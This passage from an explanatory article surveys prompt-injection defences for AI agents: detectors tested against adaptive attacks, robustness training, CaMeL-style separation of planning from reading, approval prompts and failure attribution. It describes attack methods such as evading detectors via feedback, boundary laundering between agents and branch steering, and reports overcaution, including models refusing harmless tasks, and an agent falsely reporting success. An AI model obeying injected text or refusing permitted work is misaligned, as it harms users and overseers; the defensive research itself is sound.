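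Six of the twelve were detectors. The table shows results for five of them on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The automated attacker had up to 800 attempts per scenario, and the median covers only the scenarios where it succeeded.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
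| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against MELON or PIGuard, so a test with that attack alone would have made both look secure. PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it, which fits the many false alarms Liu found. The sixth detector, Data Sentinel, hides a secret word in a test prompt and checks whether the model can still repeat it after reading the suspicious text. Adaptive attacks bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, and human contestants also defeated every defence they faced.

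These tests favoured the attacker in some respects. The automated method received the classifiers' confidence scores after each attempt, which a stranger sending e-mails would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues justify these conditions by saying they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, however much effort it takes. They also left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading outside text, because such designs would have ruled out their attacks in most of the chosen scenarios.

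Few detectors published in 2026 have been tested against adaptive attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) includes a small test, in which one detector caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks and none of 20 adaptive ones. With so few attempts, its true detection rate on adaptive attacks could be as high as about 14%, but the drop is too large to be chance. A second detector in the same paper scored perfectly on synthetic attacks but zero on paraphrased attacks written in the same tone as the surrounding text.

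Chen and colleagues ran a larger adaptive test on agents. Injections taken from live websites succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when the researchers reused them unchanged. When the researchers revised them based on each agent's responses, the injections succeeded 79% of the time on average, and up to 95% for one agent. Liu's study used only fixed attacks, so Liu describes its detection rates as upper limits.

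### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders can argue that a breakable detector is still useful if it makes attacks slower or more expensive. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers and have a place alongside other defences. But the added time and expense may be small. In their results, ProtectAI raised the median number of attempts against Gemini from 13 to 30, and MELON raised it to 20. A program can make that many attempts quickly if it gets feedback on each.

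The *LLMail-Inject* contest gives stronger support to the defenders, because its participants knew which kinds of detector they faced and could revise their e-mails after each failure. The table gives the detection rate for submissions that had triggered the e-mail tool, the average number of attempts a successful team made before its first success, and the share of teams that solved the fourth level against GPT-4o-mini. To solve that level, a team had to make the assistant send out a figure from another e-mail.

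| Defence | Attacks detected | Attempts before first success | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 89 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 159 | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 506 | 32% |
| All defences combined | 99.8% | not reported | 17% |

The combined detection rate covers only the detectors. In the contest, the full combination also included Spotlighting, which marks outside text to try to stop the model from obeying instructions in it. Teams varied widely around the averages, with some succeeding quickly and others needing thousands of attempts. In a second round with improved defences, nobody defeated GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active.

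Avoiding detection may also make an attack less effective. In the main round, the assistant called the e-mail tool in about 19% of the detected submissions and 4% of the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between staying hidden and controlling the agent. Part of the gap may instead come from test messages that contain no real attack, since these would also go undetected and do nothing.

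A detector is less of an obstacle to attackers who can practise on a copy of it. Sending hundreds of suspicious e-mails to one company is slow and may alert its staff. But anyone can download the classifiers that Liu tested, so an attacker who knows which one the company uses can revise an e-mail privately until it passes, then send only that version.

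## Training models to ignore bad context

A detector leaves the model itself as easy to mislead as before, so developers can also train the model to cope with bad text that gets through. The model has to learn to find the useful part of its context when other parts are irrelevant or false. If some of the text is hostile, it also has to learn whose instructions to follow.

### Practice with distractors

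*Lost in the Noise* provides a training set called NoisyInstruct alongside its benchmark. Every item has a question $Q$ and an answer $A$. Some also have a hint $H$ (helpful text), a distractor $D$, or both, which gives four types of training example.

| Type | What the model reads | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| $(A \mid Q)$ | Question | Answer without help |
| $(A \mid Q, H)$ | Question and hint | Use the extra text |
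| $(A \mid Q, D)$ | Question and distractor | Ignore the extra text |
| $(A \mid Q, D, H)$ | Question, distractor and hint | Use the hint and ignore the distractor |

A model trained only on examples with distractors could learn to ignore everything except the question, and the examples with hints penalise this. The calendar task resembles the last type, with the lawyer's message as the hint and the old e-mail as a distractor.

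The paper compares several ways of using these examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, a second model (the judge) scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A judge that sees only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. For example, one run might find the 28 March deadline in the lawyer's message, while another reaches the same date by adding an imaginary two-week extension to the old deadline of 14 March. Both would earn the same reward. A wrong final answer also doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge or followed a distractor.

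The Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) therefore adds a reward for finding the right source. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information and puts it between two reference tags. A judge model compares this passage with the known correct source and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows the average scores of Qwen3-4B on NoisyBench.

| Method | Random documents | Random chat history | Hard negatives |
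|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Prompting | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, outcome reward only | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with RARE | 44.7 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The paper reports 55.5 for RARE with random documents, but this appears to be an error. The harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.7, and even their ordinary mean is 51.0. With the corrected figure, most of the gain over outcome-only training comes from one set of reasoning puzzles, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. RARE did not improve the score on those puzzles with random chat history.

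Fine-tuning did worse than no training, which the paper attributes to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during new training. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the improvement, and RARE added about two more points with hard negatives or chat histories. In the larger Qwen3-30B, the total gain with hard negatives was only 2.8 points, from 41.6 to 44.4.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from resisting distractors. With hard negatives, RARE raised Qwen3-4B's score from 14.4 to 25.5 on competition maths and from 20.8 to 36.8 on hard science questions. On one set of questions that require several documents, the score rose only from 29.0 to 32.0, although the untrained model scored 73.8 on that set with random documents. A general improvement in reasoning could explain this pattern. But the share of reasoning that followed distractors fell during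 RARE training, as intended.

### Practice in an unreliable environment

NoisyInstruct puts its distractors in the prompt, but agents also encounter noise while they work. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added this kind of noise to agents' simulated training environments. In some runs, a language model changed the simulated user's behavior or some of the tool outputs, using seven of the ten kinds of noise in AgentNoiseBench, while the user's goal stayed the same.

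The agent attempted each task 64 times. Training started without noise, and the researchers then tracked the gap between success rates on the same tasks:

$$\Delta = \text{success rate in clean runs} - \text{success rate in noisy runs}$$

Whenever the gap for one kind of noise fell below 0.05, they made that noise harsher and used it in more runs, up to half of all runs.

They also compared noisy runs only with other noisy runs. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that does better than its group's average. Suppose 80% of clean runs and 20% of noisy runs succeed. In a combined group with equal numbers of each, every success would be one standard deviation above the average. In separate groups, a noisy success is two standard deviations above its group's average and a clean success is only half a standard deviation above, so the agent learns more from the rare successes under noise.

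The next table averages the results over six kinds of task, including retail, airline and delivery requests. The noisy scores come from AgentNoiseBench.

| Model | Training | Clean | Noisy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without noise | 28.6 | 22.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 29.9 | 25.9 | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 25% |
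| Qwen3-32B | Without noise | 35.9 | 27.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 37.7 | 32.1 | 15% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the agents more capable but barely changed the share of their score they lost to noise. Training with noise reduced that share by about two fifths and also slightly raised their scores when there was no noise.

Training with noise in every run worked worse than training without noise. On noisy delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 13.3 after training with noise in every run, 16.0 after training without noise, and 21.5 with the full method, which keeps some runs clean and adjusts the difficulty of the noise. It scored 20.0 when the difficulty was fixed, so keeping some clean runs mattered much more than adjusting the difficulty.

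The training covered most of the kinds of noise in the test, and several researchers worked on both the training and the test. The results therefore show that agents can learn to handle kinds of noise they trained on, but are weaker evidence about how agents handle new kinds. After training, Qwen3-8B also made fewer tool calls on noisy retail tasks, averaging 11.4 instead of 13.9. That saves time, but an agent needs extra calls to check a suspicious result.

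### Training on the instruction hierarchy

An agent can treat a truncated e-mail as a nuisance, but an injected command requires it to decide who has authority. Training on the instruction hierarchy gives the model conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking messages and rewards it for obeying the higher one. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's recent version:

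1. A higher-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as never writing the word "pixel".
2. An attacker model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the trained model break the rule. It tests the message on the current version of that model and revises it a limited number of times.
3. The trained model answers the final message several times. A short program checks each answer, and reinforcement learning favours those that obey the rule.

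The rules are easy to follow, so a failure is unlikely to mean the task was too hard. Grading with a program also avoids the errors of an AI judge, which a model could learn to exploit.

After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack the model and let them revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Adding a second copy of the model to check the first copy's answers reduced their success rate to 7.1%.

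On an internal test of injections against agents, the share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100%. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, the score rose only from 88% to 91%. The internal test used only fixed attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually climbed.

### Preference training

Another approach trains the model on both the response it should give and the one it should avoid. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) builds each training example from three parts: an input $x$ with an injected instruction, a good response $y_w$ that follows the real instruction, and a bad response $y_l$ that follows the injected one. An earlier method, StruQ, trained the model only to make the good response more likely. This may do little to make the bad response less likely, because a language model can produce so many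 different responses.

SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the trained model prefers the good response more strongly than the original did. In 2024, training with this loss kept the success rate of computer-optimised attacks mostly below 10%, while one such attack succeeded more than half the time against StruQ.

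Stronger attacks have since broken the method. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, an improved successor. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes attacks that use a model's internal structure to break defences based on fine-tuning.

*SecPO* attributes part of this weakness to the original model's role in the formula. Suppose that, after reading an injection, the original model considers the bad response 100 times as likely as the good one. If training makes the two equally likely, that is a large improvement over the original, so with $\beta = 1$ the DPO loss is already down to 0.01. This leaves little pressure to improve further, even though the model would still obey the injection about half the time if these were its only two responses.

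SecPO instead gives the original model the input without the injection. If the original model then assigns the good response 100 times the probability of the bad one, the same half-trained model has a loss of 4.6, and training continues to push it towards the good response.

The team also replaced Meta-SecAlign's simple training attacks with stronger ones, which an automated search chose from up to 240 candidates. With both changes, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The team found no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks.

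### Why a larger collection of attacks can teach less

Stronger training attacks helped in *SecPO*, but in November 2026 Zorz reported a study in which training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared attack collections from different generators. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write successful injections, and the older RL-Hammer works similarly. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer found 4,282.

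He and colleagues trained agents on each collection and then attacked them with three unfamiliar methods. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful method hijacked the agent. PIPETTE is the researchers' own generator.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
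| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced a weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the gaps is large. These comparisons are between trained agents. Zorz says the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B. For that model, training on PISmith's attacks was therefore still much better than no training.

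The numbers after fine-tuning may be low partly because the agents became less capable. After fine-tuning on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks, Llama completed about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%.

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Rewarding a generator for every success encourages it to reuse any trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both older tools are designed to encourage variety, but RL-Hammer measures variety by differences in wording, so it can score well by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such copies may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

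To measure variety, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a set of basic strategies and had another model rate how well the set explained a new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. PIPETTE pays its generator an additional reward:

$$r = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{score})$$

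A working attack earns 0.1 if known strategies explain it with a score of 0.9, and 0.8 if the score is only 0.2.

On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's strategies scored about 0.20 at explaining unfamiliar attacks, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stopped improving early in the run. PIPETTE also found the most attacks (8,299) and produced the most robust agents, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. However, the collections differed in size as well as variety, and He and colleagues do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

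Stronger attacks may have helped in *SecPO* because of when they were made. The generators in this study attacked the original agent before training started, whereas *SecPO* describes adversarial training as attacking the latest version of the model at each step. Guo and colleagues' attacker also faced the current version. Once the model learns to resist a trick, the attacker has to find another.

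### Whether models learn sources or familiar attacks

A model that learned from training to tell sources apart would follow an instruction from the user and ignore the same instruction in an e-mail. If it learned to recognise attacks instead, it would react to the wording, position or topic of the text, which would resemble the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found strong signs that models trained with StruQ and SecAlign rely on surface cues. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. After StruQ training, Llama 3 refused the second question in 90% of cases and the first in only 6%. Before that training, it had refused the second in 4%. Adding a word common in attacks, such as "override", to a harmless request increased refusals by up to 50%, while other technical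 words of similar length did not.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about system and user messages. Models trained to separate the two relied on the type of task instead of the role markers. When the training data no longer allowed that shortcut, they relied on how close the text was to the start of the prompt.

Newer methods generalise better. GPT-5 Mini was trained on simple rules about words and secrets, but it got better at resisting injections in tool outputs. The *SecPO* model also resisted instructions hidden in images, which its training did not target. Memorised phrases alone can't easily explain these results. But while GPT-5 Mini gained 11 to 12 points in conflicts that involved a user, its score stayed at 86% in conflicts between system and developer messages. A model that had learned the ranking of messages as a general rule should have improved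 on both.

Persistent attackers still find weaknesses in trained models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on the instruction hierarchy, but He and colleagues hijacked it on 92.5% of their 40 tasks, using up to 248 attempts per task. PIPETTE's training reduced this to 10%. A low success rate for attackers doesn't establish that a model judges instructions by their source, because a model that recognises many kinds of attack would also resist most of them. A more direct test keeps the words the same and changes only their source. Edelman and colleagues ran this test and found that Claude Opus 5 treated forged and real user requests almost alike.

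### Ignoring context that matters

Training a model to resist bad context can also make it ignore good context. To guard against this, Guo and colleagues include training examples in which the request only looks forbidden. In one, the higher-ranking message gives the model a password and says that it isn't confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. When they left these examples out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with the examples, the trained model scored somewhat lower on OpenAI's own measure of user preference.

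Agents can also become too cautious about their tools' outputs. He et al. found that Meta-SecAlign completed 29.9% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 40.2% for the original Llama. They suspect that giving a single reward for the whole task contributes to such drops, because an agent that ignores an injection and then gives up gets the same zero reward as one that obeys it.

PIPETTE therefore also scores individual tokens. During training, it compares how likely the model is to produce each token when given a note to ignore the injection with how likely it is when given a note to obey it. Tokens that are more likely with the first note receive extra reward. After training with this method, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed 65.0%, up from 61.9%.

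Delegated instructions remain difficult. *SecPO* excludes them from its definition of prompt injection and assumes that the agent should follow no instructions in untrusted text. PIPETTE teaches a looser rule, under which a tool output may supply information for the user's goal but cannot authorise a new one. So the assistant can take the new deadline from the lawyer's e-mail but should ignore its request to send over a signed copy. If the user had said "do whatever the lawyer asks", the assistant should also send the copy, but a model that has learned to treat every instruction in an e-mail as an attack would not send it.

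## Limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do

Detection and training make a hostile e-mail less likely to fool the model, but some attacks still succeed. Designers can instead assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the guiding rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. Ordinary software enforces the limits, so they can hold even when the model obeys the attacker.

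### Least privilege

The simplest measure is least privilege, giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. In the calendar task, the assistant has to read e-mail and write to the calendar. If the harness does not include a tool for sending e-mail, the hidden line cannot make the assistant forward the contract.

In *Sapien* (2026), a policy generator decides what each task requires and writes limits for it without seeing the data the agent will encounter. Agents with these limits completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without any, while agents restricted only by a list of allowed tools completed at most two fewer. Many of the losses came from wrong guesses about the data. For example, the generator might write "London Luxury Hotel" into a policy when the name in the database is "London Luxury".

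These drawbacks are small, but an attacker can also misuse the tools that remain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant restricted to finding and moving files could still move private ones to a public network drive. A calendar tool that can invite guests could send a contract's terms to a stranger.

### Separating reading from acting

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a stronger measure, which is to split the agent into two models. A privileged model has the tools but is never given outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, such as "$email-summary-1", and ordinary software inserts the content when it calls a tool.

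Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which a separate model reads each document and can give only a narrow answer. If the model can only answer yes or no to whether a file is an invoice, a malicious file can at most be mistaken for one.

Separating the privileged and quarantined models does not stop every attack. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a request to send Bob a document. Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the document to the attacker.

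### How CaMeL handles the calendar task

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this gap by tracking where each value came from. It could handle the calendar task like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete plan as a short program. It has seen none of the e-mails.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the e-mails in a variable whose content the privileged model never sees.
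3. The program passes the e-mails to the quarantined model and asks for the contract's deadline. The answer has to be a date.
4. The interpreter labels the date with its sources and with who may read it. Anything computed from the date inherits these labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The policy is a function that someone wrote in advance, so no language model judges the action.

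The plan could be three lines long:

```
emails = search_emails("contract")
deadline = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contract's deadline", emails, Date)
create_calendar_entry("Contract deadline", deadline)
```

The quarantined model may follow the marketer's hidden line, but it has no tool for sending the contract, and the plan contains no step that sends anything. The labels matter more if the user asks the assistant to send the contract to the lawyer, because the plan then includes a sending step and the marketer could try to supply the address. The label shows that the address came from an outside e-mail, so the policy can block the call or require the user's approval.

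A complete plan can also be checked before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the plan into a model of its possible runs and searches for a run that breaks a rule, such as by disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it sends that run to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

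*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted system completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The paper's own system, which keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59 (61%) but let a few attacks through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a much higher early completion rate for CaMeL, 67%. The model, the adaptation and the policies can all affect the completion rate.

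Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much CaMeL's policy checks reduce task completion, separately from the rest of its design. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without them and 18 with them. These are rough estimates because there were so few tasks.

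Even without policy checks, only 5 attacks succeeded in the 622 attacked runs that finished. With the checks, none succeeded in 588 runs. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in the plan. The policies therefore blocked many legitimate tasks to stop a few attacks. They might be more useful against an attacker who targets the data that a plan uses.

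The choice of policy also affects how many ordinary tasks agents complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo. Agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under a strict policy, which rejects consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. They completed 62.5% under a policy that checks the origin of each argument, and 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in defence.

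Labels protect data only if the interpreter tracks it correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer text. CaMeL could also miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step. For example, a variable might start as "rich" and change to "poor" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the variable isn't labeled secret, although its value reveals that the balance is high.

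### Several agents

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a team of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent read the database, an orchestrator summarised the result, and a third agent sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants' details, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the details to an outside e-mail address.

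The first two agents followed their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as its user's words and added the e-mail to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They proved that, in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, some user request makes boundary laundering possible. The proof assumes that users can ask agents to pass one tool's result to another.

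Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the message but not the variables' contents. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they pass between agents.

To test it, they built MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model and the share of 97 ordinary tasks the model completed. "Separate" means each agent ran the original CaMeL.

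| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, separate | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, separate | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
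| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. Every attack that had succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering, so the extension solved the problem it was designed for. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task success from multi-CaMeL, beyond that of separate CaMeL agents, as modest. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of tasks about industrial equipment, average task success was 79.5% without CaMeL, 57.9% with separate CaMeL agents and 54.7% with multi-CaMeL, so the extension lowered success by 3.2 points. On MultiAgentDojo, where they measured security, the extension lowered task success by 8.7 points. Compared with using no CaMeL, the full protection lowered task success on MultiAgentDojo by 32 points, which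 is almost half of the tasks that the unprotected agents had completed.

Stronger models generally lost less task success with CaMeL. Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. It completed 91% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84% with either version of it. None of these tests used security policies, which could lower task success further.

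### Asking the user

When a policy would block an action, the system can ask the user to approve the action. Many simpler agents also ask before taking risky actions. Asking for approval works only if the user examines each request.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts.

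An "always allow" button reduces prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking. Tallam and Miller suggest saving the user's attention for riskier actions. Their scheme allows low-risk reading without a prompt, asks for a quick confirmation when untrusted data would change the user's own files, and requires stronger approval for irreversible or external actions such as sending e-mail.

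The wording of an approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating the user's intention, tying the approval to the exact action and showing its consequences. "Add 14 March to the calendar?" gives the user little to check. Adding "A later e-mail gives 28 March" would expose the mistake, but the assistant could do this only after finding the conflict. Even a careful user can miss some attacks, such as data hidden in an outgoing e-mail as invisible characters.

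### Wrong answers within a safe plan

CaMeL can prevent text in the marketing e-mail from acting as a command, but the old thread can still supply the wrong date. The plan requires a date, so the old one, 14 March, passes, as it would pass a schema check. Both 14 March and the correct date, 28 March, would be labelled as coming from an e-mail. The policy must allow dates from e-mails into the calendar for the task to be possible, so if the quarantined model picks 14 March, the interpreter enters it.

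*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states more generally that an injection against this kind of agent cannot add a tool call, but it can still cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. The marketer could exploit this by replacing the hidden command with a false statement that the deadline had moved to 30 April.

A better plan would cross-check all the deadlines, but the privileged model has to anticipate the problem before it has any information that two dates exist. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a similar failure without any attacker. When some agents could not find data for the requested period, they returned data for a nearby one, and the requesting agent sometimes carried on because its plan contained no check.

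Labels also help little when the user asks the agent to trust a source. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can approve certain untrusted values in advance. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both on a task where the user asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a text file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without advance approvals, the agent blocked this attack but could not do the legitimate task either.

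### Why open-ended tasks are harder to protect

The calendar task suits CaMeL because the user's request largely determines the steps. A request to "deal with anything urgent in my inbox" is a poor fit because the right actions depend on what the e-mails say. The privileged model would have to plan for every kind of e-mail before reading any. Even ten independent yes-or-no conditions give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations.

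Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while their plans for computer use averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of the steps in the computer-use plans were fallbacks that did not run in a given attempt. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

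More branches also give an attacker more to exploit. Many of the plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that imitated one could get the agent to click it and open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among actions already in the plan rather than adding a new one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also concludes that trusted planning alone does not prevent branch steering.

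Some designs avoid a fixed plan. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes code within its usual loop, and a type checker rejects code that would send private data to a forbidden place. This design completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked all but one of the attacks. Since the agent reads untrusted text before it chooses its next action, its security depends entirely on the type checker.

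Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend giving each agent a narrower job. One of the banking tasks illustrates their concern. The user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and in some runs the privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named. Although the plan was fixed before CaMeL read the file, it let whoever wrote the file choose the actions. With the policy checks switched off, two attacks succeeded this way.

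## Finding the cause of a failure in a complex agent system

When an agent fails despite these limits, its developers have to work out what to repair. Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step caused a run to fail. An ordinary program often stops close to its fault and prints an error message, but an agent system can finish normally with a wrong answer and leave a log of more than a hundred steps.

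Suppose the calendar task fails in this way:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | The assistant opens the old thread, which gives 14 March |
| 6 | It opens the lawyer's message, which gives 28 March |
| 9 | It writes a note that the deadline is 14 March |
| 14 | Compaction keeps the note and removes the e-mails, which the assistant cannot reopen |
| 20 | The assistant saves an entry for 14 March and reports success |

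A developer who starts from step 20 finds a valid tool call with a date that matches the assistant's own note.

### Why larger systems are harder to diagnose

Nothing in this run signals a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested multi-agent systems, reports that failed runs often finish without a hard error signal. In those cases, someone has to notice that the answer is wrong before diagnosis can begin.

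The cause can also lie far from the symptom. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, when many later decisions already depend on it. A run of 10 steps has 45 pairs in which an earlier step could have influenced a later one, and a run of 100 steps has 4,950. Agents working together repeat each other's claims, so a developer may mistake a copy of the error for the original.

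Rerunning an agent is less helpful for finding the cause of a failure than rerunning ordinary software, because a model's choice of words is partly random and websites change between runs. If an agent solves a task in 60% of attempts, and it succeeds on the next run after a developer corrects one step, the correction may have had no effect. Even three successes in a row would happen 22% of the time without the correction.

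A run can also contain several faults, each enough to make it fail. If the assistant had also saved the entry in a colleague's calendar, correcting only the date or only the calendar would not have helped the user.

Finally, many logs record what each agent produced but leave out what it had read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these logs show the order of events but not the information behind each decision. In the calendar task, such a log would contain the note about 14 March but neither of the two e-mails.

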